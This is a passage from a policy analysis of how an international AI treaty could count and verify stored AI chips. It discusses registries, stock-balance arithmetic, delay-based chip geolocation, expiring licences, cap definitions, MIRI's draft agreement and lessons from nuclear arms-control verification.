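Even 6,000 checks seems manageable for an industry of this size, but honest owners also lose chips, for example when somebody throws away a broken server. If 1 percent of chips were missing for innocent reasons, inspectors making 600 checks would expect to find about six chips missing innocently and three missing because of cheating, and they could not tell which were which. Distinguishing an overall missing rate of 1.5 percent from an innocent rate of 1 percent would take about 5,000 checks, and would work only if the inspectors already knew the innocent rate. A treaty therefore needs strict rules about broken chips.

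### What the registry misses

Chips made before tracking began are the largest gap. Scher and Thiergart say that millions of AI chips already exist and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. Manufacturers' sales records would help, but they often end with the first buyer. The chips smuggled into China also fall into this gap, because the last accurate record of each one may name a front company in another country.

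Old chips can still pose a risk after faster ones become available. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that researchers are learning to train one model on a mixture of chip types. A developer could declare a training run that used registered chips and stayed just under a legal limit, then exceed the limit by adding unregistered older chips.

The gap should shrink much faster for chips than it would for warheads. A warhead can stay in service for decades, so a registry of new warheads would take a generation to cover most of the stockpile. AI chip sales have grown so quickly that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of all AI computing power ever sold, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A chip registry would therefore cover most of the stock when a cap took effect if it had started two years earlier, but almost none if it started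 the same day.

Undeclared factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret plant could not make leading AI chips today because the process is too large and complex. The draft agreement would halt production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor. That rule would be hard to apply to a country outside the agreement, and China already has a growing chip industry. Scher and Thiergart also warn that very capable AI might one day find ways to make chips without the existing factories.

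Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if tracking of new chips worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could be added to them afterwards. That would be a big improvement on searching indefinitely, but tracking new chips would not help inspectors find stocks hidden before the agreement.

### The stock balance

Inspectors could estimate the size of that first hidden stock by subtraction, much as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium:

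unaccounted = produced − declared − destroyed − failed

Here "destroyed" means destroyed in front of inspectors, and "failed" covers chips that broke or went for scrap without a certificate.

In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Suppose a treaty had begun then, and owners had declared 13.8 million. Inspectors had seen 0.2 million destroyed, and owners said another 0.5 million had failed. That leaves

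15.0 − 13.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5 million

or five times the 100,000-chip warehouse in the earlier example. Apart from the production total, these figures are invented. Whether the half million means anything depends on the errors.

Epoch AI relies mainly on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It says that most of its 90 percent ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Applying that factor to the total would give a range of 10 million to 22.5 million. That range is probably too wide, since errors for different chips partly cancel out, but it shows how imprecise a count based on public figures can be.

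A treaty would give inspectors the manufacturers' own records, which should be far better. The table also uses an assumed error of 0.2 million either way in the figure for failed chips, and combines the two errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Source of the production figure | Error in production | Unaccounted chips (millions of H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Public estimates | 1.5 times either way | −4.5 to 8.0 |
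| Incomplete sales records | 5% | −0.3 to 1.3 |
| Good sales records | 1% | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Near-perfect factory records | 0.1% | 0.3 to 0.7 |

Inspectors could establish that chips were missing if they had good records, but not from public estimates or incomplete records. Improving good records further would hardly help, because most of the remaining error comes from uncertainty about failed chips. An error of 0.2 million chips either way is enough to hide two warehouses of 100,000 chips each.

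Under the draft agreement, a broken chip counts as a working one until its destruction is certified. The rule would stop this error from growing, because an owner who said that 10,000 chips had failed would have to show them to inspectors. But owners might be unable to produce chips that they scrapped before the treaty.

Existing estimates leave out other things that a real balance would need. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its sales totals. Its *AI Chip Owners* also omits smuggled chips and the unsold stock held by Nvidia and other sellers. Unsold stock is by definition in storage, so the best public account of who owns AI chips excludes some of the chips that an agreement on stored chips would most need to count.

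In the long run, chips should still be easier to account for than plutonium. Any measurement of a reactor's plutonium output has some error, whereas chips can be counted one by one and have serial numbers. If the factory records are honest and complete, they could give an almost exact count of the chips produced.

A balance is harder to calculate for one country than for the world, because inspectors also have to know how many chips crossed that country's borders. China and the United States could each have good domestic records and still disagree about chips that went missing in Singapore.

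### Asking a chip where it is

Several researchers have proposed letting the chips report their own positions. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay puts a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

If a server gets a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the distance is probably under 1,000 kilometres. Timing replies to several servers in different places can narrow down the location further. The method can show that a chip is in the wrong country, but not which building it is in.

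The method doesn't work on a stored chip, which can't reply without power or a network connection. It could still save inspectors some work, because they could skip every registered chip that replied from roughly the right place that day and ask owners to produce the rest. A chip that didn't reply might be in a declared warehouse, under repair or hidden, and only a visit would show which.

The owner might also cheat by extracting the key, which would let another device in the right place reply for the hidden chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could keep their keys safe from a capable government, and they estimate that more secure ones would take at least two years to develop.

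### A licence that runs out

A more promising idea is to make stored chips useless without permission. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow themselves down unless they regularly receive a digitally signed licence. The licence could arrive as a small file, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

Suppose a state hides 100,000 licensed chips in a warehouse for two years. By the time it installs them, their licences will have expired. The state would then have to apply for new licences, which would reveal the chips to the inspecting side, or leave the chips slow. Like the tritium in a warhead, the licences would make the hidden stock depend on a supply that inspectors could watch.

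Whether a licence would expire in storage depends on how it measures time. An unpowered chip may not be able to keep track of the date, so a designer might prefer a licence that allowed a certain number of hours of use. Those hours would not run down while the chip was in storage. If each of the 100,000 chips went into storage with 30 days of use remaining, they could together perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations before stopping, at 40 percent of their rated speed. That is 200 times the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations on a single training run. The obvious remedy is to ship chips without a licence and grant the first one only after a chip reaches a declared site.

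The idea has serious security problems, most of which Baker and colleagues set out themselves:

- **Poor track record.** Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. In 2020 a team that included a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module.
- **Permanent flaws.** A manufacturer often can't repair a flaw in the hardware after the chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.
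- **Distrusted suppliers.** China might suspect that an American designer had built in a secret way to switch its chips off, and the United States might suspect a Chinese designer of building in a way to ignore the licence.
- **Conflicting incentives.** Security can make a chip slower or delay its release, and customers mostly pay for speed.

Storage makes the first two problems worse, because the owner has years to look for a flaw and nobody can send a software repair to a chip in a crate. The chips most likely to be in a hidden warehouse when a treaty begins would also be too old to have the licence feature. Engineers could add tamper-proof enclosures to existing servers, but they would need physical access to each one. Scher and Thiergart think the enclosures might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit.

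Licensing also raises a political objection, because whoever issues the licences can shut down another country's AI, whether over a violation or a trade dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also describe a milder version in which each state licenses its own chips, using a few known devices that the other side monitors. The other side could see every licence but could not refuse one. This version would probably be much easier to negotiate, and it would still expose a hidden stock of chips when the owner tried to use them.

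### What the cap counts

Whether stored chips put a country over a cap depends on what the cap counts. Suppose the cap is 850,000 H100-equivalents and a country has a million, of which 800,000 are running, 50,000 are installed but switched off, and 150,000 are in crates. The country complies if the cap counts only installed chips, but is 150,000 over if it counts all of them.

| What the cap counts | The country's total | Result | How the warehouse counts |
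|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 1,000,000 | 150,000 over | In full |
| Chips installed | 850,000 | Exactly at the cap | Not at all |
| Computing power run | 800,000 | 50,000 under | Not until somebody uses the chips |

A cap on installed chips would repeat New START's treatment of warheads. It would be the easiest to check, since inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres and use satellite images to look for undeclared ones. But the 150,000 crated chips would be a legal reserve, and the country could install them quickly if it had empty halls with power.

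Limiting how much computation chips perform comes closest to limiting the activity that worries people, such as training a very capable model. It also requires inspectors to know what the chips are doing, which involves access to secrets. The draft agreement limits training runs in this way, and idle chips don't count toward these limits.

Only a cap on chips owned would limit the reserve directly, but it would also penalise a company for keeping ordinary spares or for receiving servers before its building had power. Ownership can also be hard to determine. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use, that outside investors share ownership of some data centres, and that American companies often build abroad. A treaty would have to say whether a chip in Malaysia that belongs to an American company and serves a Chinese customer counts against Malaysia,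 the United States or China. Counting by location, as the draft agreement mostly does, seems most practical because inspectors have to go where the chips are.

Negotiators could also combine two limits, as New START did by allowing 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 800 launchers and bombers in total. A limit of 850,000 installed chips and 950,000 altogether would let the country in the example keep 100,000 spares but require it to destroy or give up 50,000 chips. The spares could stay under seal in a few declared warehouses, and a broken seal would be a warning that somebody had begun to install them. This looks like the best compromise for a cap that allows continued commercial use, although the second limit would be only as reliable as the registry used to count the chips.

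### Three crates in the same building

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft requires every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power to be in a declared site, open to inspection. It sets no overall cap on chips owned. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, even if nobody has connected them or switched them on. One of the draft's examples is three eight-chip H100 servers in one building. Three such servers crated in a warehouse would therefore break the rule unless the owner had declared them.

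On paper, this closes the gap that the nuclear treaties left open. Governments would have 120 days to list and gather all such groups, and would update their registers at least every 90 days. The agreement's governing council could also limit yearly production to stop anyone from stockpiling chips in order to withdraw and race ahead.

Inspectors would start with the largest sites. Under the timetable in an appendix, they would be monitoring every group above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by the tenth day and above 100 by the hundredth. The smallest groups would take about two years. That timetable is plausible for running data centres, which intelligence agencies mostly know about already. But a crated stock of 100,000 chips could easily take longer to find than a working site with 1,000, and the draft's sorting by size assumes that larger groups are more visible.

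The draft forbids owners to split up their chips to avoid the rule. Hiding 100,000 H100s this way would be impractical, because it would take 6,250 separate places with two servers in each. A state could hide them more easily in a single undeclared warehouse.

The drafters admit that showing a government is not running a secret project with undeclared chips is a significant challenge. They rely on sales records, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, and argue that even a classified programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. That argument is persuasive for the United States, where Nvidia knows its main customers, but less persuasive for a country that makes its own chips or buys smuggled ones.

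### Six layers, and what they see in a crate

Baker and colleagues describe six ways of checking compliance with a treaty, which they call layers, but don't propose a particular treaty. Each layer is meant to be largely independent of the others and to cover every part of the problem, including undeclared chips.

| Layer | How it deals with undeclared chips | What it can do while the chips are in storage |
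|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip won't work properly without approval | Nothing until somebody switches it on |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Sampling of chips' movements from the factory onward | Reveal that a sampled chip is missing |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signs | Sealed servers that won't work without approval | Nothing until somebody switches them on |
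| Whistleblowers | Staff report hidden chips | Work if somebody knows what is in the crates |
| Interviews | Staff contradict one another or let something slip | Work if inspectors interview the right people |
| Intelligence agencies | Spies and intercepted messages | Work without the owner's cooperation |

Baker and colleagues say that the second and third layers could each use the other's methods for finding undeclared chips, since those methods don't depend on the layers' recording devices or sensors. The devices only monitor chips that inspectors already know about. Of all the methods in the six layers, only the sampling of factory records and three ways of getting people to talk apply to a chip in a crate. The licence provides a further check when the chips come out of storage.

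Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and surprise inspections as supplements to the six because a careful state could evade them, although the effort of evading them might create new witnesses. They also observe that a system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a sensible cheat will look for that part. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including both of these, and conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part most likely to fail. Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations, and six include production tracking.

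### Could it be as manageable as nuclear verification?

Baker (2023) argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the main foreseeable difficulties of checking a treaty on training large models with specialised chips could be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. He attached two conditions. Engineers would first have to develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets. Governments would also need to set up a limited inspection system early, with the authority to expand it when they wanted.

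Past nuclear agreements support this argument. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which is surely more sensitive than the address of a data centre. Inspectors visited sites for intermediate-range missiles before sites for long-range ones, so modest inspections can lead to stronger ones. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system for each type of nuclear agreement.

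But the systems with the best record in arms limitation checked deployed weapons and left out stored warheads, so they are a weak precedent for counting stored chips. The international inspections that prevent the spread of nuclear weapons are a closer match, but their early history is less reassuring. Baker recounts that inspectors at first concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Governments strengthened the system only after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections.

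He also expected to rely on features built into the chips, but these can do little when a chip has no power. The report on six layers, on which he was lead author, is noticeably more cautious about how secure those features are.

In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) doubts that better technology would settle the matter. His example is the 1963 negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. No instrument could have determined which number was right, because each reflected how much risk a government was willing to accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors.

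For AI, Daley describes a vicious circle. A government that fears spying limits access, which leaves the other side less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. More capable AI worsens the problem because the software that detects violations can also extract secrets from data that looks harmless, including data collected years earlier.

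Much of this applies less to stored chips than to chips in use, because counting crates doesn't show an inspector how a company trains its models. But Daley also warns that lists of chips could reveal how quickly a country can bring more computing power into use, which is what a list of stored chips would show. A government that valued its reserve might refuse to disclose it for the same reason that Russia has never published the size of its warhead stockpile.

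He is also right that inspectors can't decide how many missing chips are too many. If an agreement caps each country's total computing power at several million H100-equivalents, a hidden stock of 100,000 is a few percent of the total and probably tolerable. If it bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a country could use those hidden chips to complete a banned run in an afternoon. A registry that missed one warehouse might therefore be good enough to enforce the cap but nowhere near complete enough to enforce the ban.
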